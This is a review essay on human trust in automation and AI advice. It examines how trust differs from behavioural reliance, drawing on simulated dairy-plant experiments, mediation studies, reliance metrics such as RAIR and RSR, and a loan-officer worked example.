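Eye-tracking measures reliance while people supervise a system, on the assumption that someone who relies on it will look at it, or at the raw data behind it, less often. In the studies Patton reviewed, people who trusted automation more did monitor it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, which corresponds to a little under 10% of the variation in monitoring. Patton also describes a study in which people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, although their trust did not change.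 People can also look at a system without checking whether it is right. The officers of the Royal Majesty looked at the GPS every hour and copied its error onto the chart.

### Relying without trusting, and trusting without relying

These measures all record what people do, and people may do the same thing for different reasons. A loan officer who is short of time may accept every prediction without believing that the system is any good. An officer whose employer has ordered staff to follow the system may do the same, as may one who has no other source of information. By the behavioural definition, all three rely on the system. The definition seems right for judging the consequences, because a wrong prediction will harm the applicant whatever the officer thinks. But it is a poor guide to what the officer would do with more time or a different manager.

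Lee and See mention the opposite case, in which engaging a trusted system takes more effort than it saves. A driver who parks by hand for that reason may trust the parking assistant completely without relying on it at all.

High stakes make reliance harder to measure, because a person may use a system's answer and still check it. Suppose an officer believes that the system's approvals are right 98% of the time, that a wrong approval loses the whole loan, and that a check costs $50 of working time and catches any error. The expected loss from skipping the check is 2% of the loan, which is $20 on a $1,000 loan and $10,000 on a $500,000 loan. The officer should therefore check only the larger loan, despite trusting the system equally on both. An eye-tracker would record less reliance on the larger loan, but if the check confirmed the prediction, the agreement and switch fractions would be the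 same for both.

This case also counts against Ferrario's proposal to measure trust by how little a person monitors a system, unless the people compared face the same stakes. It suggests that reliance has at least two parts: using the system's answer, and having no other protection if that answer is wrong. An officer who checks the large loan still uses the answer, but has the check as protection.

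### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require an answer, so they cannot show whether advice makes people answer when they would otherwise have declined. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, allowed people to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI system they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They counted blank and nonsensical replies, as well as "I don't know", as declining.

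In the second, third and fourth studies, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Study | No money at stake: without AI → with AI | Money at stake: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% → 3% | not tested |
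| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at every question | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Access to AI also made people less accurate. With no money at stake, they answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In the study that asked about confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

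In Study 3, a financial stake made people more careful, but not careful enough. Those with a stake asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without one, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. Under the payment rule, people gain on average from answering only if their answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The results imply an average loss over the six questions of about 36 cents for people with AI and about 3 cents for people without it.

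The drop in "I don't know" answers appeared in every comparison, so there is little doubt that it is real for questions like these. Its meaning is less certain. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, accepting it was not sensible delegation. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that it was wrong, and someone who knows nothing about a film may reasonably prefer a suggested answer to none. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when advice is usually right. They also describe it as an effect of merely having access to AI, although people with access asked for advice on most questions, so they were usually responding to an answer they had read.

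The experiments are strong evidence about reliance, but they do not show that trust caused the effect, because the researchers did not measure trust. People may have trusted the AI, or they may have found it easier to justify an answer once they had one to copy.

### Whether behaviour can stand in for trust

Some researchers would nevertheless treat following advice as a sign of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue against this in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022). They compare two experiments that set out to study trust in AI. One defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that explanations increased it. The other used a questionnaire and found no effect. Both results may be correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

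Scharowski and colleagues argue that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people who report trust will rely on the system, while researchers who record only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people who rely on the system trust it. They cite an experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. They recommend measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance with behavioural measures such as weight of advice, preferably in the same study.

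Röber and colleagues cite criticism that self-reports are unreliable and open to bias, and that people misinterpret the answer scales. They therefore measured "demonstrated trust" through behaviour, by whether people let the AI system estimate a house's price. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* makes the more practical argument that compliance and reliance are directly observable, so an engineer can model and predict them without first settling what trust is or how to detect it.

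The practical argument is a good reason to measure behaviour, but not to call it trust. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about a house in their own experiment, participants in every group handed most of the estimates to the AI. They may have trusted it, or they may have known that they had too little information to make a good estimate themselves. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so replacing a flawed questionnaire with an exact count of choices does not help to distinguish the two explanations.

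The ratings in *Why not both?* suggest how far trust and reliance can diverge. When participants switched to the model's answer, they rated their reliance on it 33% higher than when they did not switch, but their trust only 5.5% higher. Both figures are self-reports, with the weaknesses Röber and colleagues describe, but participants evidently distinguished following the model from trusting it.

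## Does trust drive reliance?

The idea that trust governs reliance comes mainly from 1990s experiments in which people ran a simulated dairy. Later researchers correlated trust scores with behaviour across many people and mostly found a weak link. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a person may rely on a system more as their own trust in it rises, even if people with high trust rely on it no more than people with low trust.

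### Running a simulated dairy

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) asked operators to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation to repeat the experiment and describes how the plant works. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator controls the heating by hand, but can either type in the pump's flow rate or switch the pump to automatic. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

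The pump had faults, and operators did not know which ones. In some sessions of the rebuilt version, it pumped 10% more than its setting, and in others its output varied at random. Its display could be wrong in the same two ways. After every run, operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100 mm line, which gave a score out of 100.

In the original experiments, trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could predict how operators would divide the work between themselves and the machine.

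That large conclusion rests on very few people. Patton lists six participants for each of the two experiments, and correlations between trust and use of .71 in one and −.16 in the other. If the .71 is a correlation across six people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97, so the true relationship could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost perfect.

Jieun Lee's replication was not much bigger. Twelve male students took part, and Lee excluded three who let the vat run dry. Trust correlated at .31 with the share of time the pump spent in automatic mode. The calculation used 324 runs, but they came from nine people with 36 runs each, and one person's runs tend to resemble each other. In the main experiment, three of the nine never used the automatic pump and three used it the whole time. Those who always used it trusted the pump more on average, but with three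 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference.

The replication also gives some reason to doubt that students' trust determined how much they used automatic mode from session to session. Across the nine combinations of faults, average trust ranged from 73 to 85 out of 100, while the pump's average time in automatic mode stayed between 60% and 68%. Most students seem to have picked a mode and kept to it whatever the pump did.

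The students also used the automatic pump far more than Muir and Moray's operators had, about 64% of the time compared with 12%. Lee suggests this was because automation had become more familiar since the 1980s. But in interviews, the students said they had found the task hard and expected the automatic pump to score better than they could, which reflects their opinion of themselves as much as their opinion of the pump.

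### Trust minus self-confidence

John Lee had already added self-confidence to the theory in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). In four experiments with a similar plant, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They tended to use automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Lee and Moray published this refinement in 1994.

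The model also allows for habit and for personal preference. In outline:

automatic use now = a × automatic use last time + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + error

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 10 percentage points and an operator's personal bias is 20 points. The operator rates trust at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence at 5. Ignoring the error, use settles at 80% of the time, because 0.5 × 80 + 10 × 2 + 20 = 80. Then a fault cuts the operator's trust to 4. Use drops to 50% on the next run, then to 35% and 27.5%, and settles at 20%. An observer who compared trust with use straight after the fault would find that the operator distrusted the automation but still used it half the time.

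In John Lee's second experiment, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. A third experiment with different faults gave similar support. These high percentages are for the whole model, so they don't show how much trust and self-confidence contribute to it. If operators repeated what they did last time and each had a steady preference, their behavior would be easy to predict even if trust had no influence.

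Operators can stick to manual control out of habit, with serious consequences. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) describe disturbances that made the plant hard to control by hand. Very few operators switched to automatic control. The others kept working by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible.

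Self-confidence can also mislead people about when they need help, because it may not match their skill. Patton cites work by Victor Riley in which self-confidence influenced the use of automation but was a poor guide to competence. Riley found no correlation between people's accuracy without automation and how often they used it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own and equally good.

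Patton's three experiments also support the idea that people compare the automation with themselves. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not increase their use, but it did not reduce their self-confidence either, so the model would predict no change. In a second task, participants identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third experiment, which used the same task, use also depended on how demanding people felt the work was.

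Comparing trust with self-confidence may also help explain why participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study so readily accepted the AI's wrong answers about film details. They had little confidence in their own answers, so even modest trust in the AI could have been enough for them to accept its answers.

### Trust as a step between reliability and reliance

People generally use a system more when it is more reliable. If they do so because its reliability makes them trust it more, trust *mediates* the effect of reliability on reliance. Researchers test this by estimating how much reliability changes trust and how strongly trust is related to reliance when reliability stays the same. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that appears to pass through trust.

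Suppose that raising an alarm's reliability from 60% to 90% makes people agree with it 20 percentage points more often and raises their trust in it by 2 points. If people who trust it 1 point more agree with it 4 percentage points more often at the same reliability, then trust appears to account for 2 × 4 = 8 of the 20 percentage points, and something else accounts for the other 12.

In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) had 44 participants fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system that was either 60% or 90% reliable. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but not on how fast they responded. It also did not explain the different responses to systems prone to false alarms and systems prone to misses. The researchers advised caution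 about treating trust as the main link between a system's characteristics and people's responses, and suggested that other factors might predict behaviour better.

A second experiment, reported in Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2016), tested 88 people on a similar task and separated responses to alarms from responses to silence. More false alarms made people comply less with alarms, and trust mediated this effect. More misses made people rely less on silence, but the evidence suggested that overall trust did not mediate that effect. Separate components of trust did mediate both behaviours, but only in the group for whom the task carried high risk, so trust may affect behaviour only when people have something to lose.

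Patton also cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues (2020), in which 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. Trust mediated the effect of the swarm's reliability on how often people followed it. But when the swarm was more reliable, people were better at accepting its correct recommendations and worse at rejecting its incorrect ones.

None of these results establishes that trust caused the reliance. The experimenters controlled reliability, but each participant's trust could vary for many reasons. A participant who pays close attention may notice that the alarm is usually right, and may therefore both report more trust and respond more often. Trust and response rate would then rise together even if trust had no effect on responding. Chancey and colleagues measured trust halfway through the session so that the measurement would come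 before some of the behaviour, but this does not rule out a common cause.

Reliance can also produce trust. Lee and See point out that an operator who never switches on an automatic controller has little chance to learn that it works, so low trust can persist after a fault is gone. Patton mentions Thomas Sheridan's older suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. A high correlation between trust and reliance could come from influence in either direction or both.

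### Changing trust on purpose

A better test of cause is to change people's trust without changing the system. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler did roughly this in *Introduction Matters* (2018). Forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated self-driving car that could require them to take over. Beforehand, one group read an introduction designed to promote trust and the other read one designed to lower it. According to *Human Factors Research*, an account of the experiment by the simulator maker Realtime Technologies, the first introduction described the benefits of automated driving and left out the risks, while the second reminded people what could go wrong.

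The groups differed moderately in reported trust. Those who had read the favourable introduction spent less time watching the road and instruments, and more time on an unrelated task. When an emergency required them to take over, they responded about 1.15 seconds later on average. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If the groups had 20 people each, a difference in collisions that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

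The drive also included two situations in which taking over was optional, and published accounts of the results conflict. According to the experiment's abstract, the group given the favourable introduction had 3.65 and 5 times the warned group's odds of overruling the car. Realtime Technologies reports the opposite, that the warned group took control 2.5 times more often. Only the second account fits the idea that trust makes people less likely to intervene. The emergency results are better evidence because they do not depend on which account is right.

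This is the best evidence here that changing what people believe about a system can change how they use it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of knowing about particular risks, because an introduction changes both. A driver who has just read about possible failures has a reason to watch the road even if their overall attitude to the car stays the same.

### Comparing one person with another

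If trust were the main cause of reliance, one would expect more trusting people to rely on automation more. Patton looked for studies that had measured both, with a questionnaire for trust and a record of behaviour for reliance, and found 25 correlations in ten papers. Eight of the 25 were negative, meaning that more trusting people relied on the automation less. The dissertation separately lists correlations between trust and monitoring. Grouping them all by behaviour gives these averages:

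| Behaviour correlated with trust | Number of correlations | Range | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the automation on | 6 | −.23 to .71 | .07 |
| Compliance with its alarms or advice | 10 | −.22 to .45 | .13 |
| Reliance, mostly in the narrow sense of accepting silence or an all-clear | 9 | .11 to .47 | .21 |
| Monitoring it, measured by eye movements | 3 | −.41 to −.25 | −.31 |

Patton's dissertation gives the average correlation for the first three rows as .15 in one place and .13 in another. It describes the .15 as weighted, but that is the plain average of the 25 correlations, and weighting them by sample size gives about .165. The difference hardly matters, because trust accounts for only about 2% or 3% of the variation in reliance with any of these averages. If both trust and reliance follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also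 show above-average reliance, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

This average is less reliable than you might expect from the number of correlations. A paper by Chien and colleagues supplies about half the total sample, and without it the weighted average falls to .10. Several correlations also seem to come from the same people. A group of 98 appears four times, and Lee and Moray's group of 18 appears three times. Another paper reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the correlation between trust and compliance, which was not significant. Patton notes that this may have skewed the average slightly.

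The relationship might also be stronger than it looks. Questionnaires and short behavioural tests both contain random error, which pulls correlations towards zero. If each measure had a reliability of .7, an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true one of about .21. People in an experiment also usually work with the same few systems under the same instructions, so their trust may vary less than it would among people choosing between an excellent tool and a useless one, which would lower the correlation further. Correcting for these problems would probably raise the correlation, but it seems unlikely to make it strong.

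Monitoring looks more closely related to trust, and Patton suggests that it may be the best behavioural measure of trust. However, the average correlation of −.31 comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 people. Patton left out a third study, in which 45 people could click to reveal more information before accepting the automation's suggestion. In that study, people who trusted the automation more looked at the extra information more often, with a correlation of .35. Patton excluded it because clicking and reading take more effort than a glance, which is reasonable, but including it would weaken the average to −.14.

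The few studies of workload that Patton found give mixed results. Busy people might be expected to rely on automation whether or not they trust it, but in one study reliance was highest when the workload was low, even though a higher workload came with more trust and more compliance. In another, people under a higher workload trusted the automation less and also looked at it less, although lower trust would normally be expected to lead to more monitoring.

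In their published review, Patton and Wickens also describe the average correlation between trust and reliance across people as "quite low". They report that in experiments that changed how reliable the automation was, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance as the automation improved. If an upgrade produces a large rise in trust scores, use will therefore probably rise less.

### Different people, or the same person later

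The operator in the earlier example, with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 5, used automation 80% of the time. Suppose a colleague has trust of 8 and the same self-confidence, but dislikes handing over control and has a personal bias of zero. By the same equation, the colleague uses automation 60% of the time, less than the operator despite trusting it more. If a fault then lowers both people's trust by 3 points, the operator's use eventually falls to 20% and the colleague's to zero. Each person relies on automation less when their own trust falls, even though comparing the two on any one day would suggest that trust reduces reliance.

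Something like this seems to have happened in the dairy experiments. The three correlations across people that Patton lists for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are all negative, between −.17 and −.23. With 18 people, correlations of that size are compatible with no relationship, so they are not evidence that trust reduces reliance. In the next experiment in the series, changes in operators' trust and self-confidence helped a model predict changes in their use of automation. Together, the results show that a strong pattern over time can exist alongside a weak one across people.

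Patton's average therefore counts heavily against using a trust questionnaire to predict which employees will over-rely on a new system. It counts much less against the claim that an employee will rely on the system more if their trust in it grows. Comparisons of the same person at different levels of trust need careful interpretation too, because the faults that lower an operator's trust also make the automation less useful. For example, an operator might stop using a faulty pump simply because it was spoiling the milk.

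Trust probably affects reliance, since the favourable introduction changed drivers' behaviour while the car stayed the same. But the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to depend on the circumstances. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's argument that trust should matter less when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping them and when they have little freedom to choose, like the loan officer ordered to follow the system.

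### Trust and AI advice

At least one study of AI advice has found a stronger link across people. Kopka and colleagues, who developed a questionnaire on trust in health advice, report a correlation of .37 between trust and reliance. Trust therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in reliance, at least five times what Patton's average implies, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The figure may be higher because people have more to lose with health advice, which would fit the finding that trust mediated responses to alarms and silence only under high risk. A questionnaire written for one kind of advice may also predict behaviour better than a general one.

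Trust and reliance do not always change together. In the radiology study mentioned earlier, the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of identical advice but did not change how much they relied on it. The introduction in the driving experiment changed both opinion and behaviour. This may be because radiologists could compare the advice with the image, while the drivers had had little chance to see how their car would behave in an emergency.

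If self-confidence matters as much as the dairy experiments suggest, answering before seeing the advice might keep people from following it when it is wrong. The veterinary radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, but Spillner and colleagues (2026) found that answering first did not reduce overreliance. Writing an answer down does not necessarily make a person confident in it, and someone who knows it was a guess has little reason to stick with it.

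## When trust and reliance are appropriate

Trust and reliance can diverge, so each needs its own standard. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, and reliance is appropriate when people distinguish right advice from wrong and follow only the right advice. A person can meet either standard without meeting the other.

### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. To quantify these, suppose the loan officer's trust is the percentage of predictions the officer expects to be right. This is a simplification, because an attitude is more than an estimate. But without a common scale for trust and capability, nobody can tell whether a score of 5 out of 7 on Jian's questionnaire is too high for a system that is right 80% of the time.

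Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If the system is right about 80% of applicants, an officer who expects 80% is well calibrated. An officer who expects 95% overtrusts it, and one who expects only 60% shows what Lee and See call distrust. They mean too little trust, which need not involve the suspicion that Jian's five negative statements measure.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the bank has used three versions of the system, which were right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and the officer expected 72%, 75% and 78%. Expected and actual accuracy both average 75%, so the officer looks calibrated on average. But actual accuracy varied by 30 percentage points and the officer's expectations by only 6, so the officer will probably use the worst version almost as readily as the best.

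Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular occasion. If the system is right about 80% of defaults but only 50% of forged documents, an officer who expects 65% from it on both tasks has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time or between situations. Suppose the system is right 84% of the time for eleven months and 36% of the time in the month after a large local employer closes. An officer who expects the yearly average of 80% in every month expects far too much of it in that month. The officers of the Royal Majesty made this kind of error. Their trust matched the GPS receiver's past record but did not fall when the antenna cable came loose.

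### Trust for the right reason

Trust can also fit a system by luck. An officer might expect 80% accuracy because the software looks professional, and the system might happen to be right 80% of the time. If an update then cut its accuracy to 60%, the software would look the same, so the officer would still expect 80%.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of people who trust a model because its interface is attractive. A project with a large budget tends to have both a good interface and a good model, so these people will often be right. Their trust is still unwarranted, because making the model worse would not reduce it.

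Distinguishing calibrated trust from warranted trust is useful, although Jacovi and Miller treat "calibrated" as another name for "warranted". *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates the two ideas on the grounds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, though warranted trust will mostly be appropriate. A single measurement can show whether trust fits a system today, but not whether it will adjust when the system changes.

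To find out how much of people's trust is warranted, Jacovi and Miller propose measuring it, changing how good the system is, and measuring it again. An experimenter could handicap the model, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Scharowski and colleagues' chatbot videos come close to this test, and most of the viewers' trust depended on the quality of the answers.

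Jacovi and Miller would probably not accept those scores as measurements of trust, because they think trust exists only where people see a risk to themselves, and the viewers had nothing to lose. The chatbot's mistakes were also obvious, whereas a bad loan prediction may take a year to discover, and until then a loan officer has little evidence for adjusting their trust. Whether trust can be warranted therefore depends partly on how soon users find out about errors.

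Jacovi and Miller also argue that people trust a system to do something specific, which they call a contract, and that researchers should state the contract. A bank may trust its system to predict defaults, to treat ethnic groups equally or to keep applicants' data private. The system may deserve trust for one of these but not the others.

### Eight ways a case can go

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) offers the most useful scheme for behaviour. It requires the two-step format. On a yes-or-no question, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how each is classified under this scheme and under an older one that ignores the first answer.

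| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Taking the first answer into account | Ignoring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | Appropriate |
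| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted | Appropriate |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the AI's advice confirms the person's first answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change it, they have followed neither the AI nor their own first judgment.

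The remaining combinations give two measures:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases that end right ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases that end right ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance. Ideally both would be 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve that, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could recognise.

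### Scoring higher with less judgment

Suppose three loan officers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each assess the same 100 applicants. Working alone, each officer would assess 65 correctly, and the AI system assesses 80 correctly. Officer and system are both right in 55 cases, only the system is right in 25, only the officer is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. The officers always keep an answer that matches the system's, so they differ only in how they handle the 35 disagreements.

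| Officer | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | RAIR | RSR | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 of 25 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 55 + 15 + 6 = 76 |
| Ben, who always follows the system | 25 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 55 + 25 + 0 = 80 |
| Chloe | 22 of 25 | 6 of 10 | 88% | 60% | 55 + 22 + 6 = 83 |

Ben scores higher than Ana without exercising any judgment. Ana catches six of the system's errors but loses more by rejecting ten pieces of good advice. A bank that looked only at accuracy would prefer Ben, and this month that would be the right choice. But Ben catches none of the errors, so he adds nothing to the system's work, and his score will fall if the system gets worse.

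An officer improves on the system when the errors they catch outnumber the correct advice they reject. For these officers, Schemmer and colleagues' version of this condition is RSR × 10 > (1 − RAIR) × 25. Chloe meets it, with 6 against 3, but Ana does not, with 6 against 10. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so Chloe is the only one of the three officers who qualifies.

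This standard is demanding. If all the system's errors were random, nobody could pick them out, and an officer less accurate than the system would do best to act as Ben does. Schemmer and colleagues accept this and intend their definition for tasks in which a good share of the errors follow a pattern. They also cite earlier automation researchers who considered it appropriate to always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time if the person is right only half the time. Ben's conduct is therefore appropriate under one published definition but not under another.

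RAIR and RSR mean little separately. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have, on average, a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two add up to 100% whenever a person switches to wrong advice as readily as to right advice, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% measures judgment. Ben's sum is 100%, Ana's is 120% and Chloe's is 148%. By this measure, Ana has better judgment than Ben, despite the lower score.

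The same sum suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. In the control group, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system but no explanations. Their RAIR was 29.6% and their RSR 71.9%, which add up to only 101.5%. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to switch and hardly able to tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

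They would have struggled to do much better. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, and this group was right 55.5% of the time before seeing any advice. The researchers had also selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

Across the whole experiment, participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. This pattern is consistent with trust making people follow advice more often without helping them choose which advice to follow. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so participants' experience of following the advice may have influenced their trust.

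### The same decisions under different measures

Researchers have not agreed to use these measures. Under the older scheme, which ignores the first answer, Ana's overreliance is 70%, because 14 of the 20 cases with wrong advice end wrong. Under the newer scheme it is 40%, or 4 cases out of 10, because the ten applicants she had already misjudged before seeing the advice are left out. Her underreliance is 12.5% under the older scheme and 40% under the newer one.

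Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments used the older scheme and ten used Schemmer and colleagues'. The other two used a third scheme, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person. It uses the confusing label "beneficial over-reliance" for a switch from a wrong answer to right advice, a switch that Schemmer and colleagues count as correct. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight underreliance.

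Two papers may therefore report very different rates of overreliance for people who behaved identically. Measuring only overreliance is also a problem, because someone who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect result. In the example above, that person would score 65.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

RAIR and RSR depend on knowing the right answer, which an officer does not know when deciding. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) objects to judging reliance this way. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the system gives both the same prediction, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. Judged by outcome, relying on the system was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Similarly, a person who is right 60% of the time would have "overrelied" by following a system that is right 99.999% of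 the time, if the system happened to be wrong that time.

Fok calls this outcome-graded reliance and prefers strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever a person should expect it to do better than they would. This standard is fairer to the person but harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what the person should have expected. It also doesn't guarantee good results, since people may misjudge their own accuracy or the system's.

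The objection is strongest for single decisions, such as when a bank wants to discipline an officer for a loan that went bad. It matters less in an experiment with many cases. Bad luck will keep even a sensible person's scores below 100%, but it should affect all groups about equally, so researchers can still compare them.

Fok also shows that people can rely on an AI perfectly and still perform poorly. Avery and Blake classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise work alone. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, so the difference between their scores comes from their own skill. Fok concludes that overall performance is the better goal. But a bank can't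 determine from accuracy alone whether its officers can catch the system's errors, as Ben's score shows.

### Why the right amount of trust is not enough

Suppose an officer knows that the system is right about 80% of applicants and that officers working alone are right about 65%. This officer's trust is calibrated, and warranted if it comes from the system's record. If the officer knows only these two figures, the best policy is to do what Ben does, because the figures don't show which 20 predictions are wrong. Fok points out that a policy based only on past performance cannot do better than the more accurate of the two parties.

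Chloe's result requires information about individual cases. Fok gives the example of a photographer who usually leaves a camera on automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it tends to fail. What the system predicts can also help show which cases to check. If the loan system rarely predicts default by mistake but often misses defaults, an officer can accept its predictions of default and spend the time checking its predictions of repayment.

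Jacovi and Miller extend this point with a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half are farmers, and the model judges 90% of the salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of the farmers. An officer who knows only the model's average accuracy might dismiss it as useless, but one who knows how it performs on each group can follow it for salaried applicants and ignore it for farmers. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to recognise when it is correct. In Lee and See's terms, the officer needs specificity as well as calibration.

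A person can also get a better reliance score without recognising errors any better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Participants who saw explanations followed the AI more, and most of its advice was right, so their scores rose. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

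### When too little trust helps

The wrong amount of trust may sometimes improve decisions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how this could happen. A person and an AI system often have some of the same evidence. If the loan officer has noticed a missed payment that the system also used, the system's prediction partly repeats what the officer already knows. An officer who treats the prediction as independent evidence counts the missed payment twice, a mistake psychologists call correlation neglect.

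In the model of Kong and colleagues, each piece of evidence makes one answer more or less likely, and the person adds up the evidence on both sides. For someone who completely ignores the overlap:

total evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Kong and colleagues treat trust as a multiplier, where 1 means full weight. They define it as a discount in behaviour that doesn't reflect any particular belief about the AI, so it is closer to what others in this field call reliance than to what they call trust.

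Suppose an officer has ten equally informative clues and is right 76.0% of the time alone. The system has five clues of the same quality, four of which the officer already has. If the officer gives the system's evidence full weight, accuracy is 75.8% by Kong and colleagues' formula. This is slightly worse than working alone because the officer counts the four shared clues twice. At half weight, the second count matters less, and accuracy is 76.3%.

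If the officer gives the system's advice full weight and ignores any overlap in their evidence, the system can do harm only if the officer already has more than half of its clues. Even then, the system must be weak enough that its few new clues don't make up for the double counting. Too little trust is also harmful because it wastes a strong system's evidence, so the system needs less capability to do better alone than with the officer. The best level of trust therefore depends on how capable the system is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's.

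Undertrust has a small benefit in this model. By the same formula, double counting at full weight can leave an officer at most about 1.4 percentage points worse off than working alone. An officer who gave the system more than full weight could lose more.

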